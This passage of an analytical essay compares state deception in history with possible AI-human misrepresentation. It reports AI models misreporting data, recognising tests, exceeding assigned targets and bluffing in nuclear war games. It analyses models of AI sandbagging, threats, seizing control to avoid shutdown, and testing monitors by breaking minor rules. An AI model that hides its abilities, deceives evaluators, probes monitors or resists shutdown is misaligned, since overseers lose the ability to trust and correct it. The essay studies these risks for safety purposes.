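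Random error would not explain that difference. Astra may have falsified labels strategically, for a reason that no longer applied once it had the explanation, or the longer instructions may have made it more careful. Either way, Astra misreported data rather than its own ability.

### Do models recognise tests?

A model that recognises tests could behave well only during them. Apollo found that Astra wrote about being in a test in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for an older model, GPT-5.5, at the same effort setting. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6 per cent. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way about how it would behave outside tests, because Astra recognised tests so often and Apollo had only three days for testing.

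Models recognise tests less often when the tests are realistic. In OpenAI's simulation of its employees' programming work, Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6 per cent of cases and Sol's in 2.8 per cent. The rate in the original sessions, which involved several models, was 0.76 per cent. These figures exclude any case in which a model recognised a test without mentioning it.

OpenAI checked whether Astra might have behaved better than Sol because it recognised that it was being tested. Astra received 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol across all tasks, and about 57 per cent fewer when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test. This is fairly good evidence that Astra was not behaving better just because it had noticed the test, at least in the cases where it would have written that down.

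In *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, a critic doubts that OpenAI's results show that Astra is better aligned than Sol. The critic cannot rule out that Astra is only pretending to behave as OpenAI intended, and adds that even a model that was not pretending could pass many of the tests. But almost any good result is compatible with pretence, so being unable to rule it out gives little reason to think Astra was pretending.

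Models do not always behave better when they recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute set Astra difficult security exercises in a simulated environment. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, yet it attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules prohibited internet access more explicitly, it did so in only 2 of 500. The institute could not tell whether Astra would have held back if it had believed the targets were real.

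A model can recognize that it is being tested without using that knowledge to deceive anyone. Training may encourage this recognition. OpenAI found that Astra reasoned slightly more about how it would be graded or monitored as training went on, though the size of the increase varied with the material.

### Bluffing in simulated nuclear crises

The most detailed evidence on bluffing comes from a game in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which language models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The powers are based on the United States and the Soviet Union of about 1958 to 1962, and their leaders closely resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

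On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action. It had 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a score that the models could not see, and counted an action as matching the announcement if their scores were within 50 points of each other.

| Model | Did what it announced | Went further | Did less |
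|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

A model that does less than it announced is doing something that resembles bluffing, while one that goes further is hiding an attack behind a milder announcement. Payne argues that Claude built trust with honest announcements when little was at stake and then exploited that trust. Its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at the lowest levels, but 60 to 70 per cent of its more extreme actions went beyond what it had announced.

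The scoring may explain part of this pattern. The conventional options are mostly 10 points apart, so a model that announced large exercises and then launched a full-scale assault would count as having kept its word. Most of the nuclear options are at least 75 points apart, so a difference of one step usually counts as a mismatch. Grouping turns by what Claude did also favours Payne's conclusion, because the most extreme actions are the most likely to exceed what was announced, even if the gaps between announcements and actions are random.

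It is also unclear how much an announcement could mislead the other side about the move that went with it. One passage in the paper describes announcements as a way of communicating within a turn. But according to the detailed description of the procedure, each side saw the other's announcement only on the next turn, when it could also see the move itself. If so, a false announcement could affect only the model's reputation.

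The models' conditional threats applied to later turns, so opponents could respond to them. Payne counted 285, and opponents made a less aggressive move after 27 per cent of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to back them up, while Claude made 34 and followed through more consistently. Opponents described GPT-5.2 as a bluffer in their written reasoning, yet they moderated their next move after 27 per cent of its threats, about as often as after Claude's (29 per cent). They might have made some of those moves without any threat.

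The game is better evidence of strategy than the programming tests, because the models' responses explicitly discussed how to exploit their opponents' beliefs. But the game also encouraged deception, because players made a public announcement and chose a private action that did not have to match it, and one of the leaders was described as cunning and unpredictable. Payne replies that each model kept its own style whichever side it played. That suggests the role did not fully determine the models' behavior, but both roles were in a game that rewarded winning.

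The game also tested statements about intentions rather than strength. On every turn, each side received an assessment of the other's forces, and neither could falsify the assessment of its own. A model that bluffs about a fictional invasion might still report its abilities accurately to a developer.

Even within the game, a model's past behaviour could be a poor guide to what it would do next. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and it seldom used nuclear weapons in games of that kind. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. Payne suspects that training had given it a preference for restraint that gave way when defeat was certain, but he could not confirm this without OpenAI's training details. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not fully explain the change. In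 one of these games, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stop short of nuclear weapons because it had so often done less than it announced. GPT-5.2 had announced a nuclear campaign for that turn, and it carried it out.

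## How might misrepresentation between a capable AI and humans play out?

Current AI systems misstate their work mostly in tasks people give them. A more capable system with aims of its own could gain more by misleading people, for instance about whether they could safely switch it off. The philosopher Simon Goldstein applied Fearon's bargaining model to a conflict between such a system and humans in *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025).

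Goldstein considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with human ones, can plan around what others will do, and have roughly human-level power. Weaker systems would pose little danger. He thinks the model does not apply to vastly stronger ones, because they would lose almost nothing by fighting. The AI side could be a single system, many copies of one system or a loose alliance. It would not need a government, and he points out that most wars today are civil wars.

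He identifies three likely causes of war. The two sides may disagree about who would win. The AI may be growing stronger, so humans cannot trust it to keep today's bargain. And the two sides may lack the obvious limits, such as sparing civilians, that help human enemies keep a war from spreading. Deception bears most directly on the disagreement about who would win.

### Why the two sides might disagree

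Goldstein gives several reasons why the winner of a war between an AI and humans would be unusually hard to predict. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test does not show how likely it is to win. Developers know little about how an AI will pursue its goals, and a system that behaves predictably in tests may do something surprising elsewhere. The fighting might take place mainly over computer networks, where neither side has much experience, and the AI would make decisions far faster than people. Biological weapons might not affect the AI. There has also been no earlier war of this kind for either side to learn from.

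Goldstein acknowledges that both sides might find the outcome equally hard to predict and still agree on the odds, but he expects them to disagree, partly because AIs and humans may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Fearon's answer to Blainey, that leaders who pooled their information would agree, assumes they would interpret it the same way. Humans may also be overconfident, especially if they think AI will always be a docile tool, and each side has a reason to bluff.

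An AI and humans might dispute a prize worth 1, such as control of a group of data centres. War would destroy a fifth of the prize, and the winner would take the rest. The AI puts its chance of winning at 0.5, so war is worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40, to it, and it will accept no less in a deal. Humans put the AI's chance at only 0.2, so they expect to win with probability 0.8 and demand at least 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The two demands add up to 1.04, which is more than the whole prize, so no deal can satisfy both sides even though war would destroy part of the prize.

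| Humans' estimate of the AI's chance | AI's minimum demand | Humans' minimum demand | Total | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.96 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1.04 | No |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 | No |

The last row represents the humans who worry Goldstein most, those who take victory for granted. In general, if war destroys a share *d* of the prize and each side rates its own chances higher than the other side does, by an amount *g*, a deal is possible only if

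*g* ≤ *d* / (1 − *d*)

When war destroys a fifth of the prize, the two estimates can differ by up to 25 percentage points. When it destroys a tenth, they can differ by only 11, and when it destroys half, no disagreement about the odds can rule out a deal. (In the online version of the article, Goldstein's formula for this condition uses one side's chance of winning where it needs the other's.)

The example also assumes that the two sides can divide the prize. Goldstein doubts that they could easily compromise over an off-switch, because an AI that accepted one would be weaker in every later dispute.

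### Does uncertainty make bluffing more effective?

Goldstein argues that bluffing may have "a larger than usual effect" because AI capabilities are already so uncertain. In the example, an AI with a 0.2 chance of winning could claim a 0.5 chance. If humans believed the claim, their minimum demand would fall from 0.64 to 0.40, and the most the AI could get would rise from 0.36 to 0.60.

A claim of strength changes people's beliefs more when they are uncertain. Suppose that every strong AI claims to be strong, and humans expect half of the weak ones to make the same claim. Humans who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the AI was strong should raise their estimate to 67 per cent when they hear the claim, while those who started at 5 per cent should raise theirs only to about 10 per cent.

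But if humans expect every weak AI to bluff, they learn nothing from a claim of strength and should stay at 50 per cent. Poor measurement makes this more likely because lies are harder to catch, which gives weak AIs less reason to be honest. A strong AI then struggles to convince anyone that it is strong. If its real chance of winning is 0.5 and humans dismiss its warning and stick to 0.2, this is the case in which no deal exists. Uncertainty may therefore do as much harm by making humans doubt true claims as by helping false ones.

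A bluffer also has to know something its opponent doesn't. Several of Goldstein's reasons for uncertainty, such as the lack of any earlier war, would leave the AI as unsure of the outcome as the humans. His claim is strongest for abilities that an AI knows it has or lacks and that humans cannot measure.

### Strength hidden until it is usable

An AI might expect humans to switch it off if they knew how capable it was. It could then hide its strength until it was able to use it, as China did in 1950. It would deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and humans would keep it running and perhaps give it more access. Like China, it would give up bargaining power while its strength stayed hidden.

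*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models an AI's choice of whether to hide its abilities. If continuing to run is worth *V* to the AI, and tests detect hidden ability with probability *η*, hiding benefits the AI as long as what it gives up by hiding is worth less than (1 − *η*)*V*. With *V* at 10 and a 30 per cent chance of detection, the AI would hide if it gave up anything less than 7. Mohseni proves that under this condition every highly capable AI in the model hides, including those whose aims agree with human ones, because they too value continuing to run. Humans would therefore learn nothing about an AI's ability from a low score, and catching an AI hiding its ability would not show that it was hostile.

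The proof assumes that an AI's ability is unrelated to its aims, that no AI chooses at random, and that highly capable AIs are not too common. If they were common, humans would presumably halt even the systems that scored badly.

Discovering that one AI had hidden its ability could make humans distrust other low-scoring systems. An evaluator might uncover the ability with better testing tools, or the AI might reveal it by using it. Suppose humans had thought that 10 per cent of low-scoring systems were secretly capable, and would halt any system they thought had more than a 30 per cent chance of being so. If the discovery raised their estimate to 40 per cent, they would halt every low-scoring system, including the weak ones that had hidden nothing.

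Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone, because such a rule gives every capable AI a reason to hide its capability. Humans could instead let an openly capable AI keep running under close supervision. If supervision reduced the AI's payoff from 10 to 8, it would still do better to reveal its capability, provided it believed humans would keep the arrangement. Hiding would bring it at most 7, even if the act of hiding did not reduce its payoff.

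### A weak system makes a large threat

A weak AI might copy Khrushchev and threaten something it could not do. For example, it could claim that copies of itself, hidden in several countries, would attack electricity grids if anyone shut it down. This would probably gain it time at first, since humans would want to investigate before they acted.

The size of the threatened attack would help the AI. Suppose the attack would do humans 1,000 units of harm, giving in would do 10, and an emergency shutdown would do 30. Ignoring the threat is then the best choice only if the chance that it is real is below 1 per cent. Above that, giving in does the least expected harm, but only if the AI makes no further demands. Giving in to four demands of the same size would do 40 units of harm, so humans who expected that many would prefer the shutdown, assuming that it works and does not set off the attack.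 The AI would therefore have to convince humans both that it could attack and that it would stop making demands.

A large threat could therefore provoke the response that the AI wanted to prevent. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three ways of fighting an AI that had spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and AI tools built to fight it. The first two would do enormous damage to human society, and a government that believed the AI's bluff might inflict that damage needlessly.

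Evidence about the AI's real resources would expose the bluff, as satellite photographs exposed Khrushchev's. Copies of a large AI need powerful computers, so investigators could look for computing power that nobody could account for. They would also have to identify who made the threat, because a human criminal could pose as a rogue AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which players acting as the American president's senior security advisers responded to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who was responsible.

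Humans who saw through the bluff would probably shut the AI down or restrict it heavily. If it survived, it would have more reason to acquire the strength it had only claimed, as Khrushchev tried to do in Cuba.

### A truthful denial that nobody can check

An AI might say truthfully that it cannot design a biological weapon, or that it does not intend to resist a shutdown, and convince nobody. Iraq's truthful denials met the same disbelief, partly because it had lied before. An AI could likewise benefit for a while from hiding a minor ability, but humans who discovered the lie might then stop believing it about anything else. They might also disbelieve it because other AI systems had lied.

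*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reverses Fearon's signalling problem for two states competing over AI. One state is about to gain a decisive advantage from powerful AI and wants to persuade its rival that it will not abuse that advantage. The rival must decide whether to attack before the advantage arrives, without yet knowing how the other state will behave. Humans would face the same choice with an AI that was growing stronger and promised restraint.

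If an AI truthfully denies that it plans to seize control, disbelief could make the denial false by making humans more likely to shut the AI down. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that either cooperates, and risks a shutdown at every step, or accepts a one-off loss to seize control for good. Suppose each step of operation is worth 1 to the AI, and the value of future steps shrinks by 1 per cent a step. If the chance of a shutdown is 0.1 per cent per step, seizing control is worthwhile only if the loss is less than about 8. If the chance is 1 per cent, it is worthwhile at any loss below about 49.

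If seizing control subtracted 20 from an AI's payoff, the AI could honestly say, in the safer situation, that it preferred to cooperate. If humans did not believe it and became ten times as likely to shut it down, it would do better to seize control. Saklakov assumes that a seizure of control always succeeds, which exaggerates the temptation, but a higher chance of shutdown would make seizing control more attractive even without that assumption.

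The AI gains nothing from the denial. Humans might not discover that it was true until they had shut the AI down and studied it, just as investigators confirmed Iraq's denial only after the invasion. Other AIs that knew of the case would then have less reason to cooperate with inspectors, since cooperation had not protected this one.

### Humans overstate their power to respond

Humans may also bluff. A developer could tell an AI that its monitors catch 90 per cent of rule-breaking when they really catch 30 per cent. If the AI would gain 10 by breaking a rule unnoticed and lose 20 if caught, then breaking the rule would gain it 1 on average at the true rate but lose it 17 at the claimed rate. Humans would benefit at first, because an AI that believed them would obey the rule.

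The AI could test the claim by breaking some minor rules. Monitors that caught 90 per cent of breaches would miss three in a row one time in 1,000, while monitors that caught 30 per cent would do so about one time in three. An AI that had thought the two rates equally likely, and got away with three breaches, would be more than 99 per cent sure that the humans were bluffing. It might also be able to test the claim without breaking a rule, by watching whether its opponents were preparing to carry out their threats, as Goebbels did in March 1936.

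An AI that had seen through a human bluff would have less reason to believe sincere warnings or offers. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that trust is already hard to establish because humans control so much of what an AI sees and believes. Humans also routinely lie to AI systems in safety tests, according to Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*. An AI might therefore mistake a real offer for another test.

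Forethought, a research organisation, wants AI companies to publish policies explaining when they intend to be honest with AI systems, an idea it credits to Lukas Finnveden. Such a policy can work only if the AI believes the company has really adopted it. A company that bluffs about its monitors gives the AI less reason to believe this, and so makes it harder to persuade a capable AI that it can safely reveal what it can do.

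### People with a stake in the answer

A deceiver may need little effort to mislead people who benefit from a wrong estimate. French staff officers in 1936 and the US Air Force in the 1950s overestimated their rivals' strength largely without being deceived, and the inflated estimates suited their interests. The people who judge an AI's strength would have interests too. A company about to release a profitable model would have reason to accept a low score on a test of dangerous abilities without looking further. The same company might exaggerate the model's abilities to investors, and a security agency that wanted a bigger budget might take an AI's empty threat at face value.

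Political leaders could also gain from exaggerating the danger. Goldstein worries that they might blame AI for unemployment and start a conflict as a diversion. Such leaders would not want to look closely at evidence that the AI was weak.

Other officials may underestimate AI because they have no experience of anything like it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) as science fiction. They may then neglect the danger of losing control of it, although they will also be less likely to start a war to stop a rival country from building it. An AI could hide its strength from such officials just by not contradicting them.

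### Could an AI prove what a state cannot?

States have trouble proving their strength without giving away secrets. Jesse Clifton, of the research group the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that advanced AIs may find this easier. In Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, which deals mainly with AIs facing each other, an AI can make a copy of itself and let its opponent inspect the copy. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities.)

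The inspection does not have to reveal everything. Suppose the AI in the data-centre dispute has a 0.5 chance of winning because it has found a flaw in human computer networks. If it described the flaw, humans would fix it and the AI would lose its advantage. Clifton proposes that each side's copies inspect the other's and report back only what the two sides need to reach a bargain. The inspectors would report the 0.5 chance but not the flaw. Humans would then lower their minimum demand from 0.64 to 0.40, and any share for the AI between 0.40 and 0.60 would leave both sides better off than war.

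AI inspectors could make inspections less dangerous than they were for Iraq. The two sides could run an AI inspector in isolation and delete it afterwards, whereas a human inspector would remember any secrets. Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni showed in 2022 that agents always have a way to avoid a wasteful conflict if they can disclose information on agreed conditions and bind themselves to those conditions.

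Even without such an arrangement, being able to prove their strength can lead AIs to reveal it. The strongest would do so because opponents would then give in without a fight. Opponents would conclude that any AI still silent was weaker, so the next strongest would gain by revealing their strength too, and so on. But this works only for AIs that want to look strong. If humans halt capable systems, weak AIs are the ones that want to prove their weakness, which is harder because an AI that can do a task could fail at it on purpose.

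Clifton gives three reasons why disclosure might not happen even between AIs. Building a more transparent successor could take so long that a rival gained a decisive lead. Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they could inspect each other. And an AI's willingness to fight might depend on so many things that only resource-intensive simulations could reveal it. The second reason seems the most serious for humans, who might face a dangerous AI before they could reliably understand a copy of it.

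Better ways of making binding promises could also do harm, because an AI or a government could use them to make its threats more credible. Clifton warns that small improvements might lead the two sides to carry out more threats. Two sides that know each other's strength exactly can still go to war if each has already bound itself to demand more than half of what they are disputing.

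## Where does the comparison between states and AI systems fail?

A capable AI might have the same reasons to mislead that Khrushchev or Mao had, but it would differ from their states in ways that make some historical lessons less useful and others more useful.

The incentive to mislead does not depend on these differences. A party that can't tell what its opponent will accept has to choose between demanding more and reducing the risk of refusal, however intelligent both sides are. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), bargaining breaks down in such cases because of strategic incentives rather than a lack of ability, so general progress in AI may not solve the problem.

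### Developers can test copies

A developer can run many copies of an AI system in the same situation, changing one detail at a time, whereas Chamberlain could not rerun the crisis of September 1938 to see how often Hitler would fight. If a system sabotages its work once in every 100 attempts, 300 runs have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case. The developer can then retrain the system, which no state could do to a rival.

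Evaluators can test copies of an AI system, so the lesson that resolve stays hidden until a crisis applies less to AI. Testing could also help with the problem Iraq had in proving its denial, because evaluators can try hard to bring out an ability that a system says it lacks.

No number of test runs would catch a system that recognised every test and misbehaved only at other times. Retraining may remove the misbehaviour or only teach the system to hide it.

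Developers can also examine a system's internal workings, but this helps only as far as they can interpret the results. Goldstein points out that an AI's plans emerge from training and are not written by hand. Clifton adds that inspectors may struggle to verify that a complex AI has shown them its real private information.

If an AI system escaped, its developer could still study the copy that remained. That would be a great advantage over ordinary intelligence work, at least until the escaped copy changed itself or found better tools.

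### An ability is not a stockpile

Satellite photographs disproved the missile gap because ICBMs needed large launch sites. An AI system doesn't need a separate site to be able to break into computer networks, and the same system can look weak or strong depending on the tools its testers give it. The lesson that better observation exposes false claims therefore applies less strongly to AI.

Investigators can still count the chips and measure the electricity supply that an AI needs. These limit how many copies can run, so measuring them would help disprove a claim about a huge hidden force. It would reveal less about what each copy could do. Estimates can also be wrong despite physical measurements. The US Air Force knew the floor space of the Soviet bomber factory at Fili and still forecast hundreds of bombers that the Soviet Union never built.

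Better observation may even increase the potential for deception, as the political scientist Robert Axelrod suggested in *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979). For instance, if an evaluator relies heavily on one test, a system that has learned to manipulate that test can mislead the evaluator more easily.

The lesson of Iraq, that a failed search may prove little, becomes more relevant when there is nothing to count.

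### Habits and strategies

States misrepresent their strength because they expect to gain by it, but an AI's false report may be only a habit from training. Models that predict bluffing from what the bluffer would lose if exposed do not apply to a system with such a habit, and a heavier penalty would not deter it.

False reports made out of habit are easier to allow for than strategic ones. If audits find that 20 of every 100 reports of finished work are false, users can discount the next report accordingly. A strategic liar might notice the audits and tell the truth only when it expected to be checked.

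The distinction between calculation and habit matters less if training keeps whatever behaviour scores well. False reports may then appear mainly where they raise the score, as if the system had calculated the benefit. Mohseni defines an AI's preferences by what it reliably does and makes no claim about its inner states. On that definition, bargaining theory can also describe a habit, as long as the habit responds consistently to gains and losses.

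Training could also produce aims that are rare among states. Clifton warns that if developers select the systems that do best relative to their opponents, a system may learn to accept a loss to harm a rival. In the earlier dispute over data centres, an AI with an even chance of winning would settle for 0.40 of the prize. If it also valued every unit that humans went without at half a unit of its own, it would hold out for about 0.47, and the bargaining range would shrink by a third. Clifton thinks an AI is unlikely to be so spiteful that it would not count conflict as a loss.

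### Whose reputation?

A state usually outlasts its disputes, but a company may replace an AI model within months. A model that expects to be replaced soon has less reason to protect a reputation for honesty, because it has few disputes ahead.

On the other hand, a popular model may run as thousands of copies at once. In the example based on Sartori's theory, a state caught bluffing lost the benefit of being believed in five later disputes. If people blamed 1,000 copies for one copy's lie, and each copy had five disputes ahead, the lie would affect 5,000 disputes. That larger loss would deter a copy from lying only if the copy cared what happened to the others, and nobody knows whether future systems will.

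Punishment can work even on systems that don't care about the future. In part of Mohseni's model, AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread at the expense of the rest. Developers can counter this by retiring variants whose goals conflict with human ones, and customers by abandoning them. Better-behaved variants then survive, even if none of the systems feared the penalty. Mohseni finds that alignment (agreement between an AI's goals and human ones) lasts only while people reliably impose such penalties, which a variant that deceived everyone would escape.

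Copies also reduce the sacrifice that some signals require. A general who sends a division into danger risks losing it, but an AI that let humans delete one of its copies might give up almost nothing.

### Strength that changes within months

The Soviet Union took two years to go from 4 ICBM launchers to 91, and AI can improve faster. OpenAI's score on the standard version of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles rose from 7.8 per cent with Sol to 62.7 per cent with Astra within a few months. A puzzle score does not measure power, but the rise suggests that an accurate estimate of an AI's ability may be out of date before anyone acts on it.

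Rapid growth in power makes the commitment problem worse. Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that rational sides may be able to keep adjusting a bargain if power shifts gradually, which makes sudden shifts more dangerous.

For example, humans and an AI might divide two prizes, each worth 1, one now and one next year. A war now would decide who got both prizes and destroy a fifth of their value. If the AI has a 0.3 chance of winning now, humans can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 2, or 1.12, from fighting now. If they wait, the AI can give them at most the whole first prize now. Next year it only has to offer them what they could expect from fighting then.

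If the AI's chance of winning rises to 0.5, a war next year is worth 0.40 to humans. Waiting can then give them at most 1.40, so a deal is possible. If the AI's chance rises to 0.9, waiting can give them at most 1.08, and nothing the AI offers today will satisfy them.

Humans have some control over AI's growth, whereas Britain had little over German rearmament. Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI systems improve and preventing them from improving themselves or each other. But competing companies and governments would have to keep to these limits, and he expects AIs to want to improve themselves because this would help them achieve their goals. He sees no easy compromise, because any improvement humans allowed would shift power towards the AI.

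### Many systems and many owners

AI systems may have no shared leadership that can make a promise or a threat on behalf of them all. Systems from different companies could want different things, and an agreement with one would not bind the others. This weakens any lesson that relies on two sides striking a bargain.

Goldstein replies that AIs could learn to act together step by step. They might start by going on strike at companies that use AI workers, then pool resources and set up schemes to protect one another. He suggests that developers could make this harder by building systems that think in very different ways. He borrows Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who holds off a mob of twenty because its members cannot coordinate.

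States were not single actors either. Iraqi employees hid documents that Saddam had ordered them to hand over, and the American armed services produced missile forecasts that favored their own budgets. These lessons about divided interests still apply to AI, especially to the humans involved. Competing companies and governments may not share what they learn about AI systems, which would let a system give each of them a different account.

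### A deception that ends the contest

Khrushchev's missile bluff failed within about five years, and the United States and the Soviet Union both survived to correct their mistakes. If humans permanently lost control to an AI, they would have no later chance to expose its deception. The many military bluffs that opponents eventually discovered are therefore less reassuring about AI than they seem.

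Axelrod studied when to use a means of deception, such as a double agent, that may work only once. In his model, the owner should save it until the stakes pass a certain level. He illustrates this with a dice game in which waiting costs money. On average, a player wins $7 by acting on any roll and $8.25 by waiting for a three or higher, but loses $3 by waiting for a six.

An AI that had one chance at a decisive deception might likewise be honest for a long time first, so its good record would be weak evidence of how it would behave when the stakes were highest. Axelrod warns that leaders may be too confident that they can predict an opponent at such moments.

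The prospect of a decisive gain also makes ordinary penalties too weak. If an AI would gain 50 from a successful deception and lose 5 from a failed one, it would do better to try unless the chance of failure was above 91 per cent. If failure meant a permanent shutdown and a loss of 50, a chance of failure above 50 per cent would be enough to deter it.

Humans can make such a deception harder by taking precautions even on slight suspicion, which in Slantchev's model leaves a strong side fewer opportunities to hide its strength. Axelrod notes that governments can sometimes divide a treaty into stages of similar importance, so that neither side ever has much to gain from breaking it. Developers could similarly expand a system's access in small steps. One lie also may well not be enough for an AI to take control, since it would probably need to succeed at many other things.

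Humans could also lose their position without a war. Mohseni points out that a peaceful bargain can leave the weaker side worse off than if the two had never met. In his model, if AI made resources five times as productive for humans, they would need a fifth of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. An AI that needed nothing from humans and did not care about them would leave them more than that only if, without a deal, they could destroy more than a fifth of what it could produce.

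According to Mohseni, Matthew Barnett has argued that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. This is plausible if the AI's goals are modest, but less reassuring if the AI would always benefit from more resources, because humans use resources too.

### Why the famous cases are famous

Even where an AI resembles a state, the best-known cases are a poor guide to what usually happens. Historians write about Munich and Cuba because war came soon after Munich and nearly broke out over Cuba. A government that hid a weapon and never used it, or quietly dropped a bluff, leaves them much less to study.

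In a hypothetical set of 200 disputes, half involve deception, and one in ten ends in war whether or not anyone lies. Deception doesn't affect the risk of war here, but a reader who studies only the ten wars that followed a deception will find that every deception they studied ended in war.

*Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) shows how much the choice of cases can matter. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett counted 58 crises in which one state tried to deter an attack on another, and found that deterrence succeeded in 34. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein used the same definition but accepted only ten of those crises as real attempts at deterrence, and at most two as successes.

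Fearon attributes the gap to who starts a crisis. A defender that looks determined scares off half-hearted challengers in advance, so those who challenge it anyway tend to be highly motivated and hard to stop. Lebow and Stein excluded many of the less believable threats, which left them with more of these difficult cases. An AI that openly defied strong safeguards would probably be unusually determined too, and its defiance would not show that the safeguards had failed to deter others.

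Researchers may disagree even about a single case. Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, notes that scholars have treated the 1958 crisis over Quemoy, an island held by Taiwan, as a deterrence success, as a failure, and as not serious enough to count. He considers case studies essential for developing theories but too biased to test them.

Adding every quiet case does not solve the problem. Suppose, as in Snidal's example, that war between two countries appears to be 10 per cent less likely when both are allied with the same superpower. If half the pairs of countries in the data never had any reason to fight, the effect on the other half is really 20 per cent.

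Published examples of deception by AI systems have a similar bias, because they include only cases that someone noticed. A system that successfully deceived its evaluators would be recorded as honest or weak.

### How leaders used the lessons of the 1930s

While deciding whether to send large forces to Vietnam, President Lyndon Johnson wrote himself a note that said "To give in = another Munich." His friend Senator Mike Mansfield repeatedly told him the comparison was wrong, according to *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021).

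In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) argued that leaders use such comparisons to think, and not only to sell decisions they have already made. Drawing on interviews with senior officials and declassified documents, he concluded that three analogies could account for America's choices in Vietnam: Munich, the Korean War, and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam in 1954.

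Leaders use analogies to judge how much is at stake, whether acting is right and how likely it is to work. In Khong's account, the Munich analogy suggests that the stakes are enormous and that using force early will prevent a worse war. But this assumes, without proof, that Hitler would have stopped if Britain had stood firm. Khong adds that analogies tend to mislead policymakers because they draw attention to similarities and hide differences.

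According to The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?*, few people who mention Munich know it in detail, yet an appeal to history can shift public support for a policy by about 7 per cent. Having lived through the events doesn't reliably prevent poor comparisons either. During the Suez crisis, Eden wrote to Eisenhower that waiting for Egypt's leader to reveal his intentions would repeat the mistake of 1936, though Eden himself had advised France against military action that year.

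The Cold War may become the next overused comparison. Jeffrey Record considers whether later American leaders might know little about it and still base critical decisions on what they take to be its lessons.

Comparisons with AI can go wrong in the same way. Someone who calls a concession to an AI "another Munich" assumes that the AI will keep demanding more, and someone who dismisses a warning about AI as "another Iraq" assumes that the danger does not exist. Historical cases are more useful for suggesting what to check, such as whether the other side could prove that its denial was true. The table lists the main lessons with the condition each depends on.

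| Historical lesson | Condition | Does it hold for AI systems? |
|---|---|---|
| A weak side can gain by claiming strength | The opponent cannot check the claim | Partly; developers can test systems they control, but would know less about one that had escaped |
| Better observation exposes false claims | Strength requires something visible | Only for computing power and other physical resources |
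| A strong side can gain by hiding | The opponent would prepare if it knew, but not on suspicion alone | Probably, if humans restrict openly capable systems and trust low test scores |
| Past lies make a true denial hard to believe | Nobody can verify the denial independently | Often, because a system can fail a test on purpose |
| Fear of exposure limits bluffing | The bluffer cares about later disputes | Unknown; it depends on whether a system cares about its copies or successors |
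| Costly signals reveal resolve | A bluffer would find the action too expensive | Doubtful where the system can sacrifice a copy cheaply |
| A rising power cannot easily promise restraint | Its strength will grow, and nothing will bind it later | Yes, and more strongly if its ability jumps, unless developers can build in a lasting commitment |
| Estimates tend to suit the people who make them | Those people gain from a particular answer | Yes, for companies and government agencies |
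| Opponents can recover from a successful deception | Neither side's loss is permanent | Yes for most errors today, but not if humans lost control for good |
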